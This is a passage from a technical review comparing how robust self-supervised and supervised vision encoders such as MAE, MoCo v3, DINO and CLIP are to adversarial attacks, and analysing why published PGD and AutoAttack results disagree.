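MAE and BEiT differ in more than their targets. MAE hides 75% of the patches and BEiT about 40%. MAE's encoder processes only the visible patches, and a separate decoder reconstructs the rest. BEiT's vocabulary comes from the image generator DALL-E, so it contains information learned from other images. Park and colleagues found that BEiT and MAE have similar attention patterns, both more local than those of contrastive models. Some of the dependence on detail could therefore come from masking itself, whatever the target.

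Huang and colleagues note that MAE is often fine-tuned with higher learning rates in its pretrained layers than BEiT and PeCo are. They also found that attacks disturbed MAE's last three layers far more than those of the other two models, and they suggest that fine-tuning changes these layers most. If so, some of MAE's fragility may arise during fine-tuning, as the model adapts from reconstructing pixels to predicting classes.

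Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the target matters. They kept MAE's pixel loss but added a second loss, which compared the features that a small pretrained transformer computed from the original and the reconstructed image. At 1/255, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 9.3% under PGD and from 0.0% to 2.3% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. The AutoAttack accuracy is still tiny, but it is higher than that of all five models in the main comparison.

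This makes it likely that the target is part of the cause. It doesn't show that frequencies are the reason, because the added loss also passes on what the small transformer had already learned. *PixMIM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained MAE to predict images with the high frequencies filtered out, but it also used a gentler form of cropping and tested robustness to changes in the type of image rather than to attacks. Attacking two MAE encoders that differ only in this filter would test more directly whether high-frequency targets make the model fragile.

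In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added adversarial perturbations to the visible patches during MAE pretraining, then fine-tuned the model as usual on clean images. Accuracy at 1/255 rose to 8.4% under PGD but stayed at 0.0% under AutoAttack. Either the pretraining produced no real robustness or the fine-tuning erased it. Testing the fine-tuned model can't show which happened, and the comparison of the five models has the same limitation.

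### A defence based on frequencies

Huang and colleagues used their explanation to design a defence that leaves MAE's weights unchanged. They sorted the training images into 1,000 clusters by their MAE features and used the class labels to learn one pattern for each cluster. The patterns contain only medium and high frequencies and are meant to fill the frequencies that an attacker would otherwise exploit. At test time, the system finds the cluster closest to the new image, classifies the image with and without that cluster's pattern, and adds the two sets of class scores.

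At 1/255, the defence raised MAE's accuracy from 1.9% to 69.3% under PGD, but only from 0.0% to 15.9% under AutoAttack. This large gap suggests gradient masking, which the design gives reason to expect. Choosing the nearest cluster is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through, so the attacks accounted for the chosen pattern but not for how the system chose it.

The researchers addressed this by replacing the choice with a smooth approximation. Accuracy then fell to 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack. They conclude that the robustness doesn't come from misleading gradients, but the test only partly supports this. The approximation relies on random sampling, which can itself weaken gradient attacks, and the attacks were still standard ones. An attacker who knew about the defence could, for example, first push an image towards the wrong cluster and then attack the classifier.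 Without such a test, 15.9% is best read as an upper limit.

The same caution applies to results on two smaller datasets, where the perturbation budget was 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the defended model kept 32.0% accuracy on photographs of textures and 23.0% on birds. These figures would be impressive if they held up, since both are higher than the ImageNet result, which was measured at a quarter of that budget.

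It is also unclear whether the defence works for the reason the researchers give. Patterns restricted to low frequencies gave almost no protection, which fits their explanation. But with a single pattern for all images, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 3.8%, so most of the benefit came from having a pattern for each cluster. There were as many clusters as ImageNet classes, so the patterns may have worked partly by indicating the correct class.

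Using MAE itself to clean attacked images fails more clearly. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification*, a 2025 study of such cleaning methods, tested MAE on CIFAR-10 and reported 88.3% accuracy on clean images and 1.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255. MAE's reconstruction can restore the perturbation along with the picture.

### Robustness to blur and missing patches

The more recent *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri, 2026) describes MAE's features as robust. It tested a fine-tuned base-size MAE on 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 80.8% as blur increased. In another test, which hid the patches to which the model paid most attention, accuracy remained high with half of these patches hidden and was still 60.8% with 90% hidden.

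The researchers call features robust if they change little under blur and occlusion. They call the occlusion test adversarial because it removes the patches that seem most important to the model. However, it doesn't search for the change most likely to cause an error, and none of their tests uses a gradient attack. Their results don't rule out MAE having almost no accuracy under PGD at 1/255.

The two papers overlap on blur, which removes fine detail much as Huang and colleagues' filter does. Their findings are compatible because Shrivastava and colleagues tested only MAE, and a model can keep 80% accuracy on blurred images while still losing more accuracy than other models. Some of Shrivastava and colleagues' other results fit the frequency explanation. MAE's accuracy fell faster under noise than under most other kinds of damage, and it performed poorly on artistic versions of objects, which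 change the texture.

Park and colleagues describe masked-image models as attending mostly to nearby patches, and link this to the models' use of fine detail. This description is hard to reconcile with one measurement of MAE, whose attention covered an average distance of 80 to 120 pixels in every layer on images 224 pixels wide.

MAE's tolerance of missing patches is less surprising, since it was pretrained on images with patches missing, but it isn't unusually good at this. *The JEPA Predictor* (2026) compared several encoders on partly hidden images. At the heaviest occlusion, MAE reached 72.3% accuracy, CLIP 73.6% and DINOv2 86.3%.

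The best result in that comparison, about 98%, came from I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels. It filled in the missing features with its pretrained predictor, which the other encoders didn't have.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

I-JEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). JEPAs predict features that an encoder computes from the missing or future part of the input. These features can leave out texture and noise, so a JEPA should be less fragile than MAE if pixel prediction is the main cause of MAE's fragility.

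Attacks on I-JEPA itself give only limited evidence. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) tested four JEPA encoders trained on 78,468 chest X-rays. The attacks were black-box, meaning they used the model's outputs but not its weights. In the worst case, I-JEPA's score for detecting disease fell by 0.12 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. White-box attacks, which also use the weights, would probably lower the score further.

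The X-ray study also replaced the features with entries from a fixed codebook. This made all four models less accurate on distorted images, and I-JEPA lost 0.15 on average. BEiT uses its vocabulary as a training target instead, but the result is a reason to doubt that discrete entries alone protect a model.

White-box attack results exist for LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that predicts how a scene will change after an action. A planner gives the model an image of the goal and chooses the actions whose predicted result has features closest to that image's. The model's training loss includes a term that spreads the features out in a Gaussian distribution, so that the encoder can't give every image the same output.

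In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked the goal image in a simulated task of pushing a block into position. They changed the image so that its features matched those of a scene with the block elsewhere. A perturbation of 4/255 reduced the planner's success rate from 87.0% to 32.3%, while random noise of twice that size had no effect. The attack also lowered success in the three other simulated tasks they tested.

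The encoder is also sensitive at much smaller budgets. When the researchers pushed the features as far as possible from their original values, a budget of 1/255 moved them about a third of the typical distance between two unrelated scenes. Bhosikar and colleagues point out that the extra training term controls how features are distributed across many images but does not limit how far they move when one image changes slightly.

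In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) also used attacks to make planning fail in LeWorldModel and in a system built on DINOv2 features. They then fine-tuned each encoder to produce the same features on attacked images as the original encoder did on clean ones. Planning success recovered almost completely in both systems. The small LeWorldModel encoder can therefore be made to resist these attacks, although its original feature-prediction training didn't make it resistant.

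Neither world-model study compares its encoder with an MAE or BEiT encoder of the same size trained on the same images. The studies show that predicting features doesn't make an encoder robust, but they don't show whether it makes an encoder less fragile than predicting pixels does.

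## Surveys of released models, including large supervised ones

Most developers download an encoder instead of training their own, and three surveys compare the available models as released. The surveys cover more objectives and far larger training sets than the controlled comparisons, but their models differ in objective, data, architecture and training recipe all at once. Some of the most useful results therefore come from comparing two models in the same survey that differ in only one or two of these ways.

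### Objectives and architectures under the same attack

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compares released encoders on tasks ranging from object detection to image search. In one test, the researchers attacked 20 ImageNet classifiers with 20 steps of PGD, using a step size of one fifth of the perturbation budget. They had first fine-tuned the self-supervised and CLIP encoders on ImageNet for 100 epochs.

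The table shows accuracy in per cent for 16 of the classifiers. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million labelled images in 21,841 classes. LAION-2B is a collection of 2.3 billion web images with English captions.

| Architecture | Pretraining | Pretraining data | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base transformer | MoCo v3 | ImageNet-1K | 82.9 | 55.4 | 39.5 |
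| Base transformer | DINO | ImageNet-1K | 83.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Base transformer | MAE | ImageNet-1K | 83.4 | 50.9 | 31.7 |
| Base transformer | CLIP | LAION-2B | 85.2 | 47.9 | 28.4 |
| Base transformer | Supervised | ImageNet-1K | 79.2 | 27.1 | 9.5 |
| Base transformer | Supervised | ImageNet-21K | 84.5 | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| Small transformer | MoCo v3 | ImageNet-1K | 79.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| Small transformer | DINO | ImageNet-1K | 81.3 | 47.9 | 30.0 |
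| Small transformer | Supervised | ImageNet-1K | 78.8 | 21.2 | 6.4 |
| Small transformer | Supervised | ImageNet-21K | 81.4 | 16.5 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | ImageNet-1K | 78.8 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | ImageNet-1K | 79.1 | 35.8 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 400 million captioned images | 80.6 | 32.8 | 18.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | ImageNet-1K | 80.4 | 28.8 | 13.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | ImageNet-1K | 83.9 | 55.3 | 37.2 |
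| ConvNeXt-B | Supervised | ImageNet-21K | 85.9 | 53.8 | 34.1 |

Self-supervised encoders beat supervised ones in every architecture for which the survey includes both. In the base transformer, they lead the supervised ImageNet-1K model by 24 to 28 points at 1/255.

Under attack, CLIP's accuracy falls between that of the self-supervised and supervised encoders, for both the base transformer and the ResNet-50. The base CLIP transformer has the highest clean accuracy of the six and was trained on about 1,800 times as many images as ImageNet-1K contains, but it does worse under attack than the three encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1K without labels.

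The pretraining objective made almost no difference in one comparison between MiDaS, which trains models to estimate how far each part of a scene is from the camera, and ordinary supervised training. A small Swin transformer, which restricts attention to local windows of the image, kept 41.4% accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 with MiDaS pretraining and 40.9% with ordinary supervised training.

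Differences between architectures can be as large as those between objectives. The supervised ConvNeXt-B was trained on the same labelled images as the supervised base transformer but scores 28 points higher at 1/255, matching MoCo v3. A supervised ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, scores 44.2% at that budget, 15 points more than the supervised ResNet-50. The four ResNet-50 encoders differ by only 8 points.

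Goldblum and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks holds for their supervised models, but the order reverses for DINO. The small DINO transformer keeps 47.9%, while the DINO ResNet-50, which is about the same size, keeps 35.8%.

The supervised baselines are a weak point of the survey. The researchers took the clean accuracies of the supervised ImageNet-1K models from timm, a public model library, so these models may have had a different training recipe from the models they fine-tuned themselves. The supervised base transformer's clean accuracy of 79.2% is also low for its type. Huang and colleagues compared masked-image models with a supervised base transformer that reached 81.8% and trailed MoCo v3 by only 3 points under PGD at 1/255. Some of the 28-point gap in the survey probably comes from the training recipe.

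The researchers also fine-tuned the pretrained encoders at different learning rates, choosing the rate that gave each one the best clean accuracy. MAE's rate was ten times CLIP's. A higher rate generally moves the weights further from their pretrained values, so MAE's score may depend less on its pretraining than CLIP's does.

### Results with a stronger attack and more budgets

Goldblum and colleagues used no attack stronger than PGD and no budget above 2/255, and their scores at 1/255 are far higher than those in the controlled comparisons. These are reasons for caution about the 39.5% accuracy at 2/255, which would be impressive for a model that never trained on attacked images.

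Switching from PGD to AutoAttack can change the gaps between models as well as their scores. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports results for both attacks at a budget of 0.001, or about 0.26/255. Under 40-step PGD, a base transformer had 48.9% accuracy and a variant that takes its input from a ResNet had 45.5%. Under AutoAttack they had 39.8% and 27.7%, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12. The gap between a small transformer and T2T-ViT-14, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches step by step, grew from 18 points to 35. Differences of a few points under PGD, such as those between MoCo v3, DINO and MAE in the base transformer, are therefore weak evidence about which model is more robust.

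Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack in their survey, ARES-Bench. For each of 1,000 images, they ran a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. A model's accuracy at ε is the share of images that need a budget larger than ε, and plotting it against ε gives a robustness curve.

A curve is useful because a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that disagreed on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and attribute the conflict to different budgets. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021), which found no advantage for transformers, used a budget of 0.062 on ImageNet, almost 16/255. At that budget, PGD reduced every model's accuracy to 0.0%, so the results could not show any difference at smaller budgets.

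Liu and colleagues publish AutoAttack results for standard models only as plotted curves, so the results are better evidence of how the models rank than of their exact scores. MoCo v3 made a ResNet-50 more robust than supervised training did, which agrees with the ranking in Battle of the Backbones. MAE made a transformer less robust than supervised training did, especially at larger perturbation budgets, whereas in Battle of the Backbones it scored far above the supervised transformer.

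In one sentence of the ARES-Bench appendix, Liu and colleagues write that MAE improves robustness. This is probably a slip, because the same sentence contrasts MAE with MoCo v3, which they also describe as improving robustness. They suggest that contrastive training makes a model more resistant to noise, but they didn't test this. Their results also can't show how MoCo v3 compares directly with MAE, because the MoCo v3 encoder is a ResNet and the MAE encoder is a transformer.

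Architecture mattered, as in Battle of the Backbones. Plain vision transformers resisted large perturbations best. Swin-B and two other transformer designs, XCiT and T2T, had higher clean accuracy but lost it faster as the perturbation budget grew. Among the standard models, size was barely related to robustness. Liu and colleagues attribute this to poor robustness in all of them, which leaves their robustness curves close together.

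### Does more labelled data help?

Battle of the Backbones includes three pairs of supervised models that share an architecture but differ in their labelled data. In each pair, the ImageNet-21K model is more accurate on clean images and less accurate under attack. With a perturbation of 1/255, its accuracy is 4.7 points lower for the small transformer, 4.0 lower for the base transformer and 1.5 lower for ConvNeXt-B. At 2/255, it is about 3 points lower in all three pairs.

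By contrast, in Liu and colleagues' AutoAttack curves, ImageNet-21K pretraining made vision transformers and ConvNeXt more robust but Swin less robust. The large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K was the most robust of their standard models.

They suggest that plain transformers benefit because they have a weaker inductive bias, meaning fewer built-in assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. A larger dataset might steer them away from misleading features. ConvNeXt doesn't fit this explanation, because it also benefited despite being a convolutional network with a strong built-in preference for local patterns.

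Differences in clean accuracy may explain part of the result. Liu and colleagues' base transformer with ordinary ImageNet-1K training had a clean accuracy of only 75.8%, while the ImageNet-21K version had 84.6%. A curve that starts about 9 points higher can stay higher at small perturbation budgets even if the typical image takes no larger a perturbation to misclassify. For Swin-B, the extra data raised clean accuracy by only 1.7 points, so its curve started only slightly higher. But clean accuracy doesn't explain the result for ConvNeXt-B, which gained 2.0 points.

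*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google, 2021) supports the view that more labels help. It compares vision transformers and ResNets pretrained on one of three labelled datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The pretraining datasets were ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K and JFT-300M, a Google dataset with 300 million images and about 375 million labels. Pretraining on larger datasets improved accuracy under both FGSM and PGD attacks at a budget of 1/255.

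The models came from two earlier Google projects, one for each architecture, so the training recipes within an architecture are probably more alike than those in a survey of unrelated releases. However, the PGD attack was weak because its eight steps of 0.125/255 only just add up to the budget, which leaves little room to correct a bad step. Goldblum and colleagues' 20 steps add up to four times the budget. The transformers trained on smaller datasets also had lower clean accuracy, so some of the improvement under attack from larger datasets could again reflect higher clean accuracy.

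The three studies don't settle whether additional labels help or hurt under an optimised attack. The effect seems to depend on the architecture, the smaller-data model's training recipe and the attack. In the one study that gives exact figures for pairs, the change is less than 5 points, much smaller than the difference between a supervised transformer and a supervised ConvNeXt.

ImageNet-21K pretraining has a much clearer benefit for natural robustness, such as accuracy on sketches or photos taken in bad weather. It raised the large transformer's average accuracy on Liu and colleagues' ten datasets from 35.4% to 57.4%.

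### The largest supervised models

Bhojanapalli and colleagues published white-box attack results for several models pretrained on JFT-300M. The largest was a ResNet with 965 million parameters, and the largest transformer had 307 million. They left a 632-million-parameter transformer out of this test because it takes images of a different size.

Larger models were generally more robust, but under PGD the gains tapered off above about 300 million parameters. All these results are for a budget of 1/255, so they don't show that any JFT model would keep substantial accuracy at 4/255.

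Mahmood and colleagues tested large models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, including two versions of the large transformer and a ResNet-152 four times as wide as the standard one. They attacked images that each model had classified correctly, using a budget of almost 16/255. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for every model under PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. This result alone doesn't rule out some robustness at a smaller budget such as 4/255.

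The same experiment shows how easily a large supervised model can appear robust. The wide ResNet-152 classified 60.9% of the images correctly after the single-step FGSM attack, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152, but it classified none correctly after PGD. Judged by FGSM alone, it would seem as good as a strong adversarially trained model at a quarter of the budget. On CIFAR-10, another wide ResNet from the same family fell from 85.2% under FGSM to 0.0% under PGD.

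No white-box results appear to be public for ViT-22B, Google's vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, which is about 70 times as large as the biggest transformer in the JFT test. Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw robustness level off above 300 million parameters, so there is no reason to expect robustness from size alone, but they tested too few models to predict robustness at ViT-22B's scale.

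Some of these models would be harder to attack without access to their weights. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested perturbations made for JFT-trained transformers on JFT-trained ResNets, and the reverse. At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. Mahmood and colleagues allowed larger perturbations. In their tests, images altered to fool a large transformer also fooled a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K in 34.3% of cases, while perturbations made for that ResNet fooled the transformer in 11.8%.

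This could protect a product whose encoder is secret, but it offers little protection to one built on a released encoder, because the attacker can download the weights and attack the encoder directly. Combining a transformer with a ResNet doesn't solve the problem either. Mahmood and colleagues defeated the combination with an attack that blends the gradients of both models, when the attacker had both sets of weights.

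### More data and larger models without an optimising attacker

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), covers the widest range of training data. Its 36 models were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and include DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, MAE and BEiT encoders as well as supervised classifiers. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after they are altered.

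They averaged this rate over six categories of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the image
- semi-transparent grids of polygons
- objects cut out of their photographs and pasted onto black or patterned backgrounds
- ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage
- ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of the objects

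None of the six involves an optimising attacker. The colour shifts are random, and the others are fixed in advance or chosen without regard to the model's answers. ImageNet-R doesn't alter the original photographs, so its success rate is an estimate based on comparing accuracy on two separate sets of images.

Zimmerli and colleagues call the setting black-box, but in a black-box attack such as Square Attack, the attacker still tries changes on the model and keeps those that work. The survey comes closest to this in an analysis that picks the most damaging of a few masks for each model, but applies that same mask to every image.

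The results therefore measure natural robustness and provide little evidence about worst-case robustness. The researchers leave for future work whether their findings hold for gradient-based attacks.

#### Training data or model size?

Across the 36 models, ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. Each figure comes from a separate fit that ignores the other factor. Larger models tend to have larger training sets (the correlation is 0.59 in this sample), so the drop associated with more data may be at least partly due to model size.

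Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

In the joint fit, the effect of ten times as much data shrinks to about half a point, while the effect of model size barely changes. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted rate by 13 points in the simple fit but only 2 points in the joint fit. With 36 models that also differ in architecture and objective, neither fit can establish a cause. Still, the joint fit gives little support to the idea that data volume alone makes models robust, even to these changes.

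Differences within one family of models are easier to interpret. Attacks on two large CLIP transformers from the MetaCLIP project had an average success rate of 27.1% for the model trained on 400 million images and 24.3% for the one trained on 2.5 billion. For BEiT v2, a masked-image model, adding ImageNet-21K labels during fine-tuning lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that more labelled data improves natural robustness.

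An average can hide the effects of the kind of training data. A third large CLIP transformer, trained on 2 billion images selected by a quality filter, resisted random colour changes better than either MetaCLIP model but did worse under the most opaque circles, where its success rate was 87.7%. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

#### DINOv2 and the role of the objective

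The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest average attack success rate in the survey, at 10.3%. The largest SigLIP models nearly matched it after training on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as evidence that careful selection of images can matter more than quantity.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. DINOv2 also has a different objective, and its largest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, is one of the biggest models in the survey. The classifiers also differ. CLIP classified images zero-shot, whereas the original DINO and MAE encoders used linear classifiers trained on ImageNet.

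The average attack success rate was 27.9% for contrastive models, 28.4% for self-supervised ones and 34.3% for supervised ones. The rates vary widely within each group, and Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the training method has only a limited effect. The groups are also loosely defined, since the self-supervised one includes BEiT models fine-tuned on labelled images and PaliGemma, a vision-language model.

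#### Training against the masks

In a small test, people could still recognise the masked photographs. Six participants sorted them into ten easily distinguished classes and averaged more than 93% accuracy at every opacity. At the highest opacity, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.2%, a base-size CLIP transformer 69.1% and the base-size DINOv2 model 86.5%.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on images with a lighter, simpler mask raised its score at the highest opacity to 87.2%, slightly above that of DINOv2, which has more than three times as many parameters. The fine-tuned network also handled masks with shapes, sizes and rotations that were not in its training data, but it remained vulnerable to masks in new colours.

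## Why the studies rank the objectives differently

Some of the disagreements between these studies are too large to be noise. Two teams each fine-tuned a base-size, MAE-pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 1/255. Their models had nearly the same accuracy on clean images (83.6% and 83.4%), but under attack Huang and colleagues measured 1.9% accuracy and Goldblum and colleagues measured 50.9%.

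The ranking of the objectives changes too. The table shows percentage accuracy under PGD for the three kinds of base transformer that both teams tested.

| Pretraining | Huang and colleagues, 0.5/255 | Huang and colleagues, 1/255 | Goldblum and colleagues, 1/255 | Goldblum and colleagues, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 32.1 | 11.9 | 55.4 | 39.5 |
| MAE | 14.3 | 1.9 | 50.9 | 31.7 |
| Supervised | 26.2 | 8.8 | 27.1 | 9.5 |

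MoCo v3 comes first in both studies, but MAE is well below the supervised model in one and far above it in the other.

### What could explain a gap of 49 points?

Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the 1.9% figure could be too low only if the attack exceeded its perturbation budget. The 50.9% figure could come from a more robust model or from an attack that missed some adversarial examples.

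The fine-tuning recipes may have differed. Goldblum and colleagues used mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another. They also used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right class to the others. Huang and colleagues don't describe their fine-tuning in as much detail, though the similar clean accuracies suggest a similar recipe.

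Label smoothing could raise a PGD score without making a model more robust, though neither team tested this. Smoothing pushes the scores of the wrong classes towards each other, so the cross-entropy gradient may point towards an average of many wrong classes instead of the easiest one to reach.

Fine-tuning can also affect some encoders more than others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested 240 combinations of pretrained model, loss and fine-tuning method on six datasets, and found that these choices interact in complex ways. That study used adversarial fine-tuning, but if the same holds for standard fine-tuning, changing how the encoders are fine-tuned could change the ranking of the objectives as well as their scores.

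Step size is a less likely cause. Croce and colleagues warn that a badly chosen step size or number of steps can make a model look more robust than it is. Huang and colleagues don't state their step size, but a bad choice would have raised their scores, so it wouldn't explain why those scores are low. Goldblum and colleagues used a step size of one fifth of the perturbation budget, which is an ordinary choice.

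Attack settings can still matter a great deal. In their supplement, Huang and colleagues limit the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. At the larger of two budgets, the supervised model has 0.2% accuracy under PGD but 20.8% under the basic iterative method, which is normally PGD without the random starting point. Both attacks had 20 steps and the same budget, so some other setting probably differed. The leader also changes with the attack. At the smaller budget BEiT is ahead under PGD, with 64.8% to MoCo v3's 61.1%, while MoCo v3 is ahead under AutoAttack. (The AutoAttack budget was also only about half as large.)

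### Was the budget in the same units?

A difference in units best fits the numbers. Before an image enters a network, software normalises it by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation σ, which is about 0.225 for the usual ImageNet settings. An attack that changes a pixel by ε therefore changes the normalised value by ε/σ, more than four times as much.

If the attack code instead applies the limit ε to the normalised image, each original pixel value can change by only ε × σ. A nominal budget of 1/255 would then be about 0.225/255. Neither paper states whether the budget applied before or after normalisation, so what follows is conjecture.

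If Goldblum and colleagues applied the perturbation after normalizing the images, their 2/255 would be about 0.45/255 on the original pixel scale. Their 39.5% for MoCo v3 would then be reasonably close to the 32.1% that Huang and colleagues measured at 0.5/255. For MAE, the gap would shrink but not close, with 31.7% from Goldblum and colleagues against 14.3% from Huang and colleagues. The 53.6% that Goldblum and colleagues reported for DINO's base transformer at a nominal 1/255 would also be easier to reconcile with the results of Çağatan and colleagues, who measured 57.9% for a frozen version of that encoder at 0.25/255 but only 8.4% at 1/255.

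The supervised model also fits, for a slightly different reason. The survey took its supervised accuracies from the timm library, where some models use a σ of 0.5. These include a common family of supervised vision transformers, to which the survey's supervised models apparently belong. For this family, nominal budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 would really be 0.5/255 and 1/255. Huang and colleagues measured 26.2% and 8.8% at those budgets, within a point of the survey's 27.1% and 9.5%. The match could be a coincidence, because the two supervised models had different clean accuracies.

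If the conjecture is right, the survey's attacks on the supervised transformers had more than twice the budget of its attacks on the self-supervised ones. That could account for much of self-supervision's apparent lead of 24 to 28 points in the base transformer. It could also explain part of ConvNeXt's lead over the supervised transformer.

Attacking a single fine-tuned model both ways would show how much the choice matters. RobustBench's sample code avoids the problem by defining the attack on images with values from 0 to 1, so that ε is on the same scale for every model.

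Until someone runs that check, the lower figures are the safer guide to robustness at 1/255. AutoAttack reduced the same MAE model to 0.0% accuracy at that budget. Liu and colleagues, who also used AutoAttack, found MAE less robust than supervised training.

### A ranking that depends on the attack and the classifier

Rankings can change even when the encoders' weights and the attack budget stay the same. Parmar trained linear probes on three frozen encoders (DINOv2-Large, DINOv2-Giant and MoCo v3-Large) in *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a project at the Indian Institute of Science. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent for two of them. The attacks have a budget of 1/255. Batch normalisation is a layer in the classifier that rescales the features.

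| Test | DINOv2-Giant | MoCo v3-Large |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.12 | 5.98 |
| AutoAttack | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| PGD, without batch normalisation | not given | 11.32 |
| AutoAttack, without batch normalisation | 3.08 | 6.26 |
| ImageNet-C (ordinary corruptions) | 78.73 | 48.81 |

DINOv2-Giant has twice MoCo v3's accuracy under PGD but slightly lower accuracy under AutoAttack. This reversal is weak evidence on its own. All the scores under attack are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which suggests a test set of 5,000 images. If so, MoCo v3 classified 194 images correctly under AutoAttack and DINOv2-Giant classified 164, a difference that could be chance. Without batch normalisation, the counts would be 313 and 154, a difference too large to be chance.

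DINOv2-Giant's lead also collapsed under AutoAttack, which removed almost three quarters of the accuracy that PGD had left it, but only about a third of what PGD had left MoCo v3. PGD evidently missed many more adversarial examples for DINOv2-Giant than for MoCo v3, so its results were misleading about which encoder was more robust. Both encoders scored very low under AutoAttack.

On ordinary corruptions, DINOv2-Giant leads by 30 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of that lead comes from the pretraining objective, because DINOv2-Giant is also larger and was trained on over a hundred times as many images.

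#### What the batch-normalisation layer changes

Batch normalisation replaces each feature v with

γ(v − μ)/s + β,

where μ and s are the feature's average and spread in the training data, and γ and β are learned. At test time all four are fixed numbers, so the layer and the linear classifier after it could merge into one linear classifier. Removing the layer therefore doesn't change which classifiers are possible. It changes which one training arrives at.

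For MoCo v3, the classifier without the layer was 1.78 points less accurate on clean images but almost twice as accurate under PGD. Parmar found that the effect of removing the layer varied with its average scale, which was above 1 for MoCo v3 and below 1 for the DINOv2 models. Removing the layer made the DINOv2 models less robust. Parmar concludes that much of the gap between the encoders under PGD comes from the classifier.

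Gradient masking probably does not explain MoCo v3's gain from removing the layer. A layer that enlarges the features tends to make the classifier more confident, which should weaken PGD and raise the score, but MoCo v3 scored lower with the layer. Removing the layer also raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.88% to 6.26%, and one of AutoAttack's losses is unaffected by the scale of the class scores. At least part of the gain is therefore probably real. One possible reason is that dividing by s magnifies features that hardly vary between clean images, some of which may be easy for an attacker to change.

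A linear probe measures an encoder less directly than it seems to. The choice of classifier might also help explain why MoCo v3 is less robust than DINO in Çağatan and colleagues' tests of frozen transformers but more robust in Goldblum and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned ones, though nobody has tested this.

### How a classifier's scaling can weaken an attack

Large class scores can also cause gradient masking. Take a classifier with two classes, in which the right class's score exceeds the other's by m. The cross-entropy gradient is proportional to

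1 − p = 1/(1 + eᵐ),

where p is the probability of the right class. For m = 5, this factor is about 0.007. Multiplying both scores by 10 raises m to 50 and shrinks the factor to about 2 × 10⁻²².

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the shrinkage matters only because computers round. Once m passes about 17, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower the right class's score becomes zero. The part that would raise the other score also rounds to zero once m reaches about 100, or sooner if it shrinks further on its way back through the network, and PGD then has no direction to follow.

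Researchers can test for this problem with little compute by dividing all the class scores by a constant and running PGD again, as Croce and Hein did with a published defence.

Overconfidence of this kind probably doesn't explain the survey's high scores. Goldblum and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It was 0.22 for the fine-tuned DINO ResNet-50, which had an accuracy of 79.1%. Complete certainty about every image would have produced an error of 0.21, so the model must often have been less confident than it should have been. Mixup and label smoothing tend to cause this underconfidence.

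### Why one budget isn't enough

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives an example of two classifiers that both separate a set of points perfectly. One has a smooth boundary that runs very close to half of the points and far from the rest. The other has a winding boundary that stays a moderate distance from all of them. At a small budget, an attacker can fool the smooth classifier on half the points and the winding one on none. At twice that budget, the attacker can still fool the smooth classifier on only half the points, but can fool the winding one on all of them.

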